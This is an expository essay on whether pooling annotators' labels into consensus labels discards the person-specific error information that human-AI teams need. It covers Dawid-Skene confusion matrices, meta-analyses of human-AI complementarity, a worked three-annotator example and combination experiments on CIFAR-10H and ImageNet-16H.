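# Consensus labels and individual judgements in human-AI teams

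## The claim, the terms and the record of human-AI teams

Many AI systems that help people classify things learn from labels that other people supplied. A developer asks several annotators to label each item, such as a photograph or a website comment. Annotators disagree, so the developer usually reduces their answers to one consensus label per item and trains the system on that. This is a sensible way to get close to the ground truth, meaning the correct label where one exists independently of the annotators. It also has a drawback that appears only when the system starts to work with a particular person.

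Suppose one annotator often mistakes horses for deer and four colleagues do not. The consensus label is "horse", so the mistake disappears from the training data. This helps a system that works alone, but a system that advises this annotator could have used the mistake to learn to give less weight to their "deer" labels. The claim is that pooled labels remove the information about who makes which mistakes, that a teammate needs this information, and that a team built without it may do no better than its stronger member. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) make this criticism in *L2CU*, where they say that earlier work on human-AI cooperation relied on a single, global model of the user, overlooked individual errors, and lost accuracy as a result.

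The claim that pooling removes the information follows almost entirely from arithmetic, but whether restoring it improves a team's performance is an empirical question. The answer depends a good deal on how the system uses the restored information.

### How many labels become one

Majority vote assigns each item the label that most annotators chose. It counts careless and careful annotators equally, and it has little information to use when an item has only one or two labels. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) notes that practitioners often use it anyway because it is simple.

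The classic alternative comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often each observer makes errors in patient records, even when nobody knows the right answer. Their method uses a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a person assigns each label to items of each true class. One row might show that a person labelled 85% of the horses they saw "horse" and 15% "deer".

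With everyone's confusion matrix in hand, Bayes' rule gives the probable true class. Write π_j(k, ℓ) for the probability that annotator j gives the label ℓ to an item of true class k. Then

P(true class is k, given all the labels) ∝ P(k) × π_1(k, ℓ_1) × π_2(k, ℓ_2) × …

where P(k) is how common class k is, ℓ_j is the label annotator j gave, and ∝ means "proportional to". A "deer" from someone who often confuses the two animals now counts as only weak evidence against "horse". The multiplication assumes that annotators err independently of one another once the true class is fixed. Where they share a blind spot, their agreement will look like truth.

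Neither the matrices nor the true classes are known at the start, so the procedure alternates between two steps. One estimates each item's probable true label from the current matrices, and the other re-estimates each annotator's matrix from those probable labels. The documentation of Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, describes both steps, and Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

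It is also hungry for data. A matrix for ten classes has a hundred cells, and an annotator who labelled thirty images cannot fill them. Crowdlab, the method of Goh and colleagues, therefore estimates less about each person. It trains a classifier on majority-vote labels, then takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions and the annotators' labels. An annotator's weight is

w = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − b)

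where s is the rate at which this annotator agrees with others on the same items, and b is the accuracy of always giving the commonest label. Perfect agreement earns a weight of 1, and doing no better than that lazy rule earns 0. In a demonstration, Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, fifty simulated annotators, five of them deliberately bad, labelled about 300 items. Majority vote recovered the truth for 85.8% of items and Crowdlab for 98.0%. The data are a toy, so the size of the gain says little about real annotation projects.

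Both methods also produce information about individual annotators. Dawid and Skene's procedure produces a confusion matrix for each annotator, and Cleanlab's software gives each one a quality score and names the class on which that person does worst. A classifier trained only on the consensus labels receives none of this information. Developers could keep it, so losing it is at least partly a choice. But it describes the annotators, who are often not the people who will later use the system.

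A pooled model treats all users as one average person. A profile-aware model uses information about the errors of the individual user or the user's group. An annotator profile is a pattern of labelling errors that such a group shares.

### Four uses of a person's own judgements

"Train on individual judgements instead" sounds like a single proposal. It covers at least four, and they call for different systems.

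- A developer can make the person's judgements the target. An imitation model learns to reproduce one person's own labels, so its ideal answer for a horse that this person calls a deer is "deer". A perfect copy is wrong wherever the original is.

- The judgements can be evidence from which to infer the truth. The system takes the person's label on the present case, allows for that person's known errors and adds its own reading of the item. In the formula above, this means replacing P(k) with the classifier's probability for the image at hand, a variant that Goh and colleagues include among the methods they compare. Learning to complement means training a system to combine its own prediction with the person's label into one decision.

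- The judgements can guide the division of work. Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases it handles and which it passes to a person. A developer can also make the AI especially good at the cases this person tends to get wrong, and tolerate more errors on the rest.

- Sometimes no shared truth exists, and the person's judgement is itself the standard. Readers can differ over whether a comment is offensive without any of them being mistaken, and a consensus label then outvotes a view. Predicting each person's own opinion has difficulties too. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that such models do better for annotators who agree more with others, while the number of labels a person had supplied showed no significant positive association with performance.

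The aims conflict when the person is wrong, because an imitation model should reproduce the error and a system that infers the truth should avoid it. The claim about consensus labels is strong for some of these uses and weak for others, and a good result for one use does not imply a good result for the others.

### What counts as a successful team

Complementarity means that a human-AI team is more accurate than both of its baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this "synergy" and use "human augmentation" for the weaker condition that the team is more accurate than the person alone.

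In practice, there is a large difference between a team that outperforms people alone and one that also outperforms the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants saw an item with an AI prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points but the team was still 4 points worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, which is complementarity. Complementarity also requires the two partners to make mistakes on different items, so a low error correlation (the degree to which their mistakes coincide) matters as well as accuracy.

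Summaries of the field can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits for teams, but that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently.

### The record

Vaccaro and colleagues examined how often human-AI teams outperform both people alone and the AI alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of all three. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

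The results are given as Hedges' g, which puts different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points below its comparison. On average, the teams scored below the better of the two partners (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but well above people working alone (g = +0.64).

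The average combines tasks with very different results. In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, g was −0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content, it was +0.19. The creation figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. Labelling and diagnosis, where consensus labels are mainly used, are decision tasks.

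Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the team outperformed both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the results for the hotel reviews and the birds, but the meta-analysis does not test it directly.

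The pooled effect size of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team, because nearly all the variation among the effect sizes (97.7%) reflects something other than sampling error. The human baseline is also an average over participants, so the pooled figure would not show whether an AI complemented some of them very well and others badly.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022–23 alone. Later evidence suggests that this was not the start of an improvement. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and code experiments with generative AI, and by late October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better partner (g = −0.35).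 Only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison, and humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### A less pessimistic reading

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, think the 2024 conclusion was too pessimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave participants no chance to learn about their AI partner. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback.

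Six of the researchers shared the coding of features like these, with two coding each study independently. Julian Berger, one of the six, settled disagreements. The team then ran Bayesian meta-regressions, which estimate how g differs between experiments with and without a given feature while averaging over many statistical models. The estimates against the better partner were as follows.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
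|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The evidence for feedback on its own is modest. The estimated difference is 0.34, and its interval just includes zero. The evidence is stronger for feedback combined with explanations of the AI's output. Among experiments with explanations, g was 0.60 higher in those with feedback (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can repeatedly check whether the AI was right.

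This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The encouraging result in the table rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between experiments that may differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues added the 2024 moderators to their models one at a time, and the direction of the effects did not change. They say, however, that only experiments that vary feedback directly can settle the causal question.

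One of the ten feedback studies, listed in the supplement to Berger and colleagues' preprint, is an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed 65,840 answers from that experiment item by item. On average, the teams had done better than either people or the AI alone, but almost all of the gain came from people deferring to the AI when it was right. On every item that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. So people can be unable to spot their partner's errors even when they get feedback and their team does better on average.

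Conversation may be different. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed answers from 667 people who worked on multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two language models. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adjusted to the model, but that current models do not yet adjust to the person.

That asymmetry is close to the complaint about consensus labels. Feedback lets a person learn where the AI errs, and a profile-aware model would have the corresponding information about the person. But neither the 2024 meta-analysis nor the Max Planck reanalysis tests whether pooling caused the shortfall. Vaccaro and colleagues coded eleven features of each experiment, such as the type of AI and the type of task, and Berger and colleagues added feedback, practice, incentives and several others. Neither list includes a feature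 describing the labels the AI learned from. In some of the tasks, such as predicting basketball results, events rather than annotators determine the right answers. Misplaced trust could produce the same negative average with or without pooled labels. An experiment to isolate the effect of pooling would need to keep the people, the items and the AI's accuracy fixed, and change only what the system has learned about its user's mistakes.

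## A worked example: three annotators with different errors

The drawback of pooling is easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand. Three annotators label photographs from ten equally common classes, including planes, birds, horses, deer, trucks and cars, and each annotator confuses one pair. Annotator A calls 60% of planes "bird" and 60% of birds "plane". B does the same with horses and deer, and C with trucks and cars. Each annotator labels the other eight classes correctly. The error patterns come from a simulation by Pitawela and colleagues; the other numbers are chosen for convenience.

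A is always right on eight classes and right 40% of the time on the other two, which gives an accuracy of (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.88. B and C also have an accuracy of 0.88.

### A perfect consensus

The three annotators now vote on each photograph. When the photograph shows a plane, A will probably say "bird", but B and C both say "plane" and outvote A. The same happens with every other class, so the majority label is correct for every photograph, and its accuracy is 12 points higher than any single annotator's.

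This is excellent training data for a system that will work alone. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of a set of invented facts right. Because the experts made different mistakes, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer.

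But the consensus labels no longer show the three annotators' mistakes, so a developer who keeps only those labels cannot tell A from B.

### The rule for combining a person and an AI

Suppose that the AI now has to work with A. There are two pieces of evidence about each photograph, the AI's reading of the image and A's label, and Bayes' rule combines them:

P(y | x, h) ∝ P_AI(y | x) × P(h | y, person)

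Here y is a possible true class, x is the photograph and h is the person's label. P_AI(y | x) is the probability the AI gives class y. P(h | y, person) is the entry in this person's confusion matrix for answering h when the truth is y. This is the single-annotator variant of Dawid and Skene's formula described earlier. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers developed this version and tested it on photographs (*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, 2021).

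The independence assumption now applies to the person and the AI. Among planes, A must be no more likely to say "bird" about the ones the AI gets wrong than about the ones it gets right. This is true in the example because the toss of a weighted coin determines whether A makes a mistake.

The AI's probabilities also need to be calibrated, which means that answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Kerrigan and colleagues rescale the probabilities before applying the rule.

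### Why the pooled matrix loses accuracy

Suppose the AI makes no errors on the four classes that nobody confuses. On the other six, it always identifies the right pair and assigns 70% probability to one class and 30% to the other. The class given 70% is correct 70% of the time. The AI's accuracy alone is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82.

Suppose also that the developer kept only an average of the information about the annotators. A labels planes correctly 40% of the time, and B and C do so 100% of the time, so the pooled matrix has "plane" at 80% and "bird" at 20% for planes. The other five confusable classes have the same figures.

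Consider a photograph to which the AI gives 0.7 for plane and 0.3 for bird, and which A labels "bird".

| | Plane | Bird | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Chance of the label "bird", pooled matrix | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.24 | Bird (63%) |
| Chance of the label "bird", A's own matrix | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Product | 0.42 | 0.12 | Plane (78%) |

With the pooled matrix, a "bird" label from A favours bird by 4 to 1. With A's own matrix, the same label favours plane by 3 to 2, because A says "bird" more often about planes than about birds.

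The team scores follow from comparing these odds with the AI's. At 70% accuracy, the AI's odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, which is too weak to overturn the pooled matrix's 4 to 1. The pooled team therefore always gives A's answer and scores 0.88, the same as A alone. With A's own matrix, the AI's 2.3 to 1 outweighs A's 1.5 to 1 on planes and birds, so the team gets 70% of those right. A's matrix has no errors for horses, deer, trucks and cars, so the team uses A's label and gets all of those right. The team scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, which is better than either partner alone.

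A better AI changes the picture.

| AI's accuracy within the pairs | AI alone | A alone | Pooled team | Person-specific team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 85% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 0.994 | 0.88 | 0.994 | 0.998 |

At 85% the AI's odds are 5.7 to 1, higher than the pooled matrix's 4 to 1, so the pooled team now gives the AI's answer every time. It no longer repeats A's mistakes about planes, but it also overrules A about horses and trucks, where A is never wrong. The pooled matrix's 80% is too high for A on one pair and too low on the other two, and it fits B and C no better. Depending on how good the AI is, one error or the other lowers the team's accuracy, and in all three rows the pooled team does no better than its stronger member.

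Knowing a person's individual errors helps most when the AI and the person are about equally good. The benefit of using A's own matrix is 6 points in each of the first two rows, peaks at 8 points when the AI is 80% right within the pairs, and then falls steadily to 0.4 points in the last row. In that row it still removes two-thirds of the remaining errors, but there are few to remove.

The example favours the claim in one respect, because A mislabels planes and birds more often than not, so reversing A's labels for them would raise accuracy even without useful advice from an AI. If A swapped the two only 40% of the time, and B and C made their own errors at the same rate, each would score 0.92 alone. With the 70% AI, the pooled team would also score 0.92 and the person-specific team 0.94, a gain of 2 points instead of 6.

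The team's accuracy also depends on the AI's calibration. If the AI is still right 70% of the time within the pairs but reports 95% confidence, its odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the pooled matrix, and the team's accuracy falls to 0.82, worse than A alone. Kerrigan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the team's accuracy depends on the AI's odds for the correct class as well as on how often the AI is right. The person-specific team avoids this loss in this example because A's matrix rules out any error on the classes where A's label should override the AI's.

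### What happens if the AI imitates A

A labels 60% of planes "bird" and 60% of birds "plane", so an imitation model that predicts A's most frequent label makes these mistakes on every plane and bird. It scores 0.80, while A scores 0.88.

This model does well by its own standard, since it agrees with A on 92% of photographs. It could classify more accurately, as well as A does, by labelling a random 60% of planes "bird" and the rest "plane", but its agreement with A would then fall to about 90%.

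The model is useless as a teammate for A because it labels a plane "bird" whenever A does, and A is right whenever they disagree. No method of choosing between their answers can therefore beat A's own accuracy of 0.88.

This depends on A's errors being systematic. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on a single expert can outperform that expert if the expert's errors are random, because the right answer is still the most frequent and the model can always choose it. If A still mislabelled 12% of items but the errors were spread evenly over all classes and wrong labels, the model imitating A would score 1.00.

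### What breaks the example

The vote worked because A, B and C had different weaknesses. If all three swapped planes and birds 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong on 65% of those photographs, and the consensus would score 0.87, slightly worse than each annotator. Keeping the individual labels would not help the developer either, because A would appear to be right on 76% of planes and birds when checked against this consensus, but the true figure is 40%. Abreu and colleagues think such cases are common, since non-experts often share misconceptions.

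The person and the AI can share errors too. Suppose both rely on the same blurred wing, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The rule multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, although the evidence supports only 80%. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that this double-counting becomes more likely as the AI improves. If the AI already extracts everything the image reveals about its class, a person who sees only the same image has nothing to add, but the rule still counts their label as new evidence.

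They illustrated the difference with simulated people and photographs of skin lesions. When the simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated AI made the best team. When the simulated person was a copy of the AI's image classifier, the team was most accurate with the worst-calibrated AI. In the worked example, overlap would distort only the team's confidence, because one partner always outvotes the other, but it could change the answers if the AI's confidence varied from image to image.

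A confusion matrix also assigns the same chance of error to every plane. But A might mislabel every plane photographed from below and label all other planes correctly. If 60% of planes are photographed from below, and A's errors on birds follow a similar pattern, A's matrix is the same as before and the team with the 70% AI still scores 0.94. A system that could identify the photographs A mislabels could score 1.00. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same simplification. Its simulated dermatologists are equally likely to mislabel every image of a given class, however clear the image is.

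Some evidence suggests that differences between items can matter more than differences between people. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Items varied more in how often they attracted errors (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than annotators did in how often they made them (0.30). The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. The exact figures deserve little weight, because four people are too few to show much about how people vary and the measure of ambiguity was derived from the annotations themselves.

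One remedy is to model the person and the item together. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the theory of school tests, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Its model adds a separate ability for each class and keeps a matrix for the kinds of error. In the simplest form of the model, A's 40% chance of labelling an average plane correctly rises to 83% for a plane that is two units easier and falls to 8% for one that is two units harder. Across six datasets, models of this family inferred the true labels more stably than most alternatives, though not always most accurately. Recovering the traits of people and items also became harder as the number of traits grew.

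A's error rate on planes is hard to estimate when A has labelled few photographs. If A has labelled thirty, about three of them show planes, and there is a 35% chance that A got at least two of those right and so looks reliable on planes. Even with twenty planes, the estimate of A's 60% error rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and A would have to label 200 photographs to see twenty of each class. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) used one set of parameters for all participants because each had supplied so few labels.

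Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten labelled images could be enough for a useful combination. They start from a prior matrix in which the person is equally accurate on every class, set that accuracy from the classifier's performance in training, and then use the labels to update the matrix. *PLACO* (2026) uses a prior of the same family so that it needs fewer labels from each person. But ten images over ten classes is one image per class, so the resulting matrix must be almost entirely the prior. It may be good enough to weigh a typical person's labels against the AI's, but it could hardly reveal that A confuses planes with birds.

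More detailed models of each annotator can even reduce accuracy. Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding the Essence*, describe a dataset with 38 annotators and 1,000 labels in five classes. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 41% of the true labels, while four more elaborate methods based on it recovered only 33% to 38%. Chen, Feng and Zhang's own method learns a few prototype matrices from everyone's labels and models each annotator as a mixture of them. Its average accuracy over eleven datasets was about 3% higher than that of earlier methods.

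If the developer already knows that everyone errs like A, B or C, they can identify a newcomer's pattern from five photographs of planes or birds and five of horses or deer. Someone like A would label all five planes or birds correctly only 1% of the time, and someone like B would label all five horses or deer correctly just as rarely. A person who makes no mistakes in either set is almost certainly like C. Ten photographs are then enough, instead of 200, provided that the newcomer fits one of the three patterns.

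Finally, a formula makes the decision in this example, whereas in most real systems a person does. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, estimated how people combine the evidence when they make the decision. In the experiment they drew on, online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, saw an AI's response and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but they gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight it should have under Bayes' rule. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the workers reached 85%, while the model alone scored 88%.

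Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule raised the GPT-4o teams to nearly 88%. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, it did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't use. So a person who makes the final decision can add something the rule leaves out, at least when the AI is weak.

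The workers' caution would keep A from benefiting from the AI, because A presumably does not know about the trouble with planes and birds. Suppose A knows they are right 88% of the time overall and so gives every label odds of 7.3 to 1. The best AI in the example gives odds of 99 to 1 within the pairs. If A gives those odds 0.29 of their proper weight on the log-odds scale, they shrink to less than 4 to 1, so A never switches to the AI's label. The team therefore scores 0.88, although the AI scores 0.994 alone.

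## Object recognition: adding one person's label to a classifier's

In the worked example, a team that used the average annotator's confusion matrix did no better than its stronger member. In experiments with real people and photographs, however, a person and a classifier combined using the average person's matrix outperformed either alone. Using a separate matrix for each individual has so far done no better than using the average, but the people in these experiments labelled too few images to test individual matrices fairly.

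### The photographs and the people

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 labels for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and called the result CIFAR-10H. Each of 2,571 online workers labelled 200 images, 20 from each class, so every image has about 51 labels from different people.

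Peterson and colleagues tried to improve classifiers by training them on the proportions of people who chose each class, instead of one label per image. This raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on photographs of related but unfamiliar things, such as zebras in the horse class. So consensus labels omit information about which images people find ambiguous, which is useful even to a classifier working alone. The proportions include that information, but they don't show who gave which answer.

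The second dataset, ImageNet-16H, comes from Steyvers and colleagues. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 classes and distorted each at four levels of noise, making 4,800 images. Each of 145 participants labelled about 200 of these and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Each image has labels from at least six people. The average participant was wrong on about 10% of the least noisy images and 40% of the noisiest.

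### Combining a classifier with the average person

Kerrigan and colleagues tested their combination rule on both datasets. They used 70% of the images to estimate the confusion matrix and calibrate the classifier, and the rest to measure accuracy. Because each participant had labelled few images, they picked one person's label at random for each image and treated these labels as one person's, so the confusion matrix was pooled across participants.

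They calibrated the classifiers by temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 2, for example, odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1. Only T has to be learned, which helps explain why ten labelled images could be enough. For ResNet-110, one of the classifiers, calibrating on ten images cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.2 points to 3.0, and using 5,000 images did not reduce it further.

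On CIFAR-10H, the composite person was wrong on 4.6% of images and a ResNet-164 classifier on 6.1%. Combining the two reduced the error rate to 2.9%. On the least noisy ImageNet-16H images, the person was wrong on 10.0%, a VGG-19 classifier on 11.1%, and the combination on 6.6%. The weaker ResNet-110 was wrong on 11.3% of CIFAR-10H images, more than twice as many as the person, but combining it with the person still gave a lower error rate, 3.8%, than the person had alone.

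A pooled matrix worked here but not in the worked example because the example's AI always gave 70% to one class of a confusable pair, so the pooled rule always chose the same partner's label. Real classifiers put nearly all the probability on one class for some images and spread it across several for others, and the rule can use the person's label for the second group. When Kerrigan and colleagues discarded the probabilities and kept only ResNet-110's top label, the team was wrong on 4.7% of images, about the same as the person alone.

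Which classes a person confuses also matters. A simpler version of the rule replaced the matrix with one number, the person's overall accuracy. It needed few labels, but it was less accurate than the full-matrix version when plenty of labels were available.

The person and the classifier also made different mistakes. In one test, the composite person and ResNet-164 were both wrong on 1.0% of CIFAR-10H images, and their errors had a correlation of 0.14. For ResNet-110 and ResNet-164, the figures were 4.3% and 0.47, and adding ResNet-110's labels made ResNet-164 less accurate. The rule treats the person's and the classifier's errors as independent, and Nalisnick and colleagues found in the ImageNet-16H data that better classifiers made the combination's stated confidence less reliable. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study people who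 make the same mistake by treating AI advice as independent of what they already know.

### When a weaker partner still adds something

Steyvers and colleagues built the correlation into their model. Each partner has an internal score for every possible label, and the true label tends to score higher than the others. Call the average difference, in standard deviations, the partner's strength. Write a_s for the stronger partner's strength, a_w for the weaker partner's, and ρ for the correlation between their scores on the same image. If their scores are equally variable, the formula for the strength r of the combination can be rearranged as

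r² = a_s² + (a_w − ρ a_s)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term is what the weaker partner adds. It is zero only when a_w / a_s equals ρ. If the ratio is higher than ρ, the weaker partner adds evidence, and reducing the correlation would make the team more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues derive this condition. If the ratio is lower than ρ, the weaker partner's scores mostly reflect noise that both partners share, but they can still help because the rule uses them to subtract that noise from the stronger partner's scores.

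In a choice between two labels, accuracy at strength r is Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Partners who are right 80% and 70% of the time therefore have strengths of 1.19 and 0.74. With a correlation of 0.4, roughly what Steyvers and colleagues estimated for a person and a classifier, the team would be right 80.7% of the time. With no correlation, that would rise to 83.9%. At a correlation of 0.62, the ratio of the two strengths, the weaker partner would add nothing. Two partners who are each right 80% of the time would reach 84.3% at a correlation of 0.4. These team accuracies are upper limits, because the formula leaves out the information lost when a person reduces their impressions to one label and a rough confidence rating.

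Two people's scores were correlated at about 0.7, as were two classifiers' scores. Steyvers and colleagues therefore tested whether a person with a classifier outperforms both two people and two classifiers, which is harder than outperforming the team's own members. This happened only when the person and the classifier had similar accuracy, though the classifier could be somewhat worse. With the correlations they used for their theoretical predictions (0.33 for a person and a classifier, 0.62 for two people), adding a second equally good person would raise the accuracy of a person who is right 80% of the time to 82.5%. Adding a classifier that is right only 75% of the time would do the same.

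People can improve a classifier's results even when they are less accurate than the classifier. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) used a simpler method to combine answers for the same images. At the highest noise level, adding a person to one or more classifiers always improved accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information contributed. Their full model, averaged over five classifiers, was right on 93.3% of the least noisy images and 74.8% of the noisiest. Removing its correction for errors on particular classes lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points, while removing the participants' confidence ratings lowered it by 0.5 and 1.0 points. Across all the versions of the model they compared, the two contributed about equally. The error correction describes the average participant,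 while a confidence rating comes from one person looking at one image. So a system can get some individual information by asking people how sure they are, without any record of their past mistakes.

### A proposed limit on shared errors

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a stricter condition, a threshold for the error correlation above which no rule based on the partners' answers and confidence can outperform both. They also report a correlation of R = 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy on ImageNet-16H. The general idea is sound, but the threshold doesn't hold.

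For two partners with the same accuracy a, their formula reduces to a² / (1 − a). At 80% accuracy this gives a threshold of 0.64 / 0.2 = 3.2, but their explanation of the formula gives 0.8. No correlation can exceed 1, so the threshold rules nothing out at 80% or at any other accuracy above about 62%. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, where the threshold roughly equals a. The 0.8 seems to come from using that approximation far outside its range.

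Guo and colleagues also say that higher accuracy makes complementarity harder, and that nearly perfect partners need a correlation near zero. But their threshold rises with accuracy in every version. Their formula for the largest possible gain has a more basic problem. It gives a team accuracy of 90% when one partner is right 80% of the time and the other guesses at random, although random guesses contain no information about the answer.

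For 16 classes, they put the threshold at 0.19 and report an observed threshold of 0.20. The results of Kerrigan and colleagues don't fit this. Their composite person and VGG-19 had error correlations between 0.21 and 0.25 at the four noise levels, and the combination outperformed both partners at every level. The threshold concerns rules that use one confidence score per partner, while this combination rule uses the classifier's probabilities for all 16 classes, so the result is not quite a strict counterexample. But a developer who relied on the threshold would have rejected combinations that outperformed both partners.

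The R of 0.94 is weaker support than it looks. Noise makes people, classifiers and teams all less accurate, so almost any forecast based on the members' accuracy will correlate with the team's. Across the eight combinations of two classifiers and four noise levels that Kerrigan and colleagues tested on ImageNet-16H, the error rate of the better member alone correlates at 0.99 with the team's. These figures are averages over many people, which correlate more strongly than results for individual pairs. But Guo and colleagues do show that their model fits the data better than one based on accuracy alone.

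Their most useful result is that pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and pairs above it only 0.3. This supports the view of Steyvers and colleagues that shared errors limit a team's gains. It is unclear how they analysed 4,000 pairs, because 145 participants and 20 classifiers make only 2,900 unless some pairs count more than once at different noise levels. It is also unclear how they applied the theory to CIFAR-10H, because the theory requires confidence ratings and the task that Peterson and colleagues describe asked workers only to click on a label.

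### What a matrix for each person adds

Kerrigan and colleagues also tried the rule with a separate confusion matrix for each participant, estimated from 25 of that person's labels. The table compares the error rates with those from using the pooled matrix, which they estimated from about 5,000 labels.

| Images and classifier | Composite person | Classifier | Team, pooled matrix | Team, individual matrices |
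|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet-16H, lowest noise, VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, highest noise, VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.9% |

The individual matrices did no better, and they did slightly worse on the noisiest images. Small differences mean little, since Kerrigan and colleagues report the pooled team's result at the lowest noise level as 6.0% in one place and 6.6% in another.

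This is evidence against the strong form of the claim about consensus labels. The classifiers had learned from one label per image and the matrix wasn't specific to any one person, yet the teams still outperformed either the person or the classifier alone. It is much weaker evidence that individual errors don't matter. Each person gave only 25 labels across ten or sixteen classes, or about two per class, so an individual matrix was mostly the prior, adjusted a little for how accurate the person seemed to be. Perhaps surprisingly, it still came close to a matrix based on 200 times as many labels.

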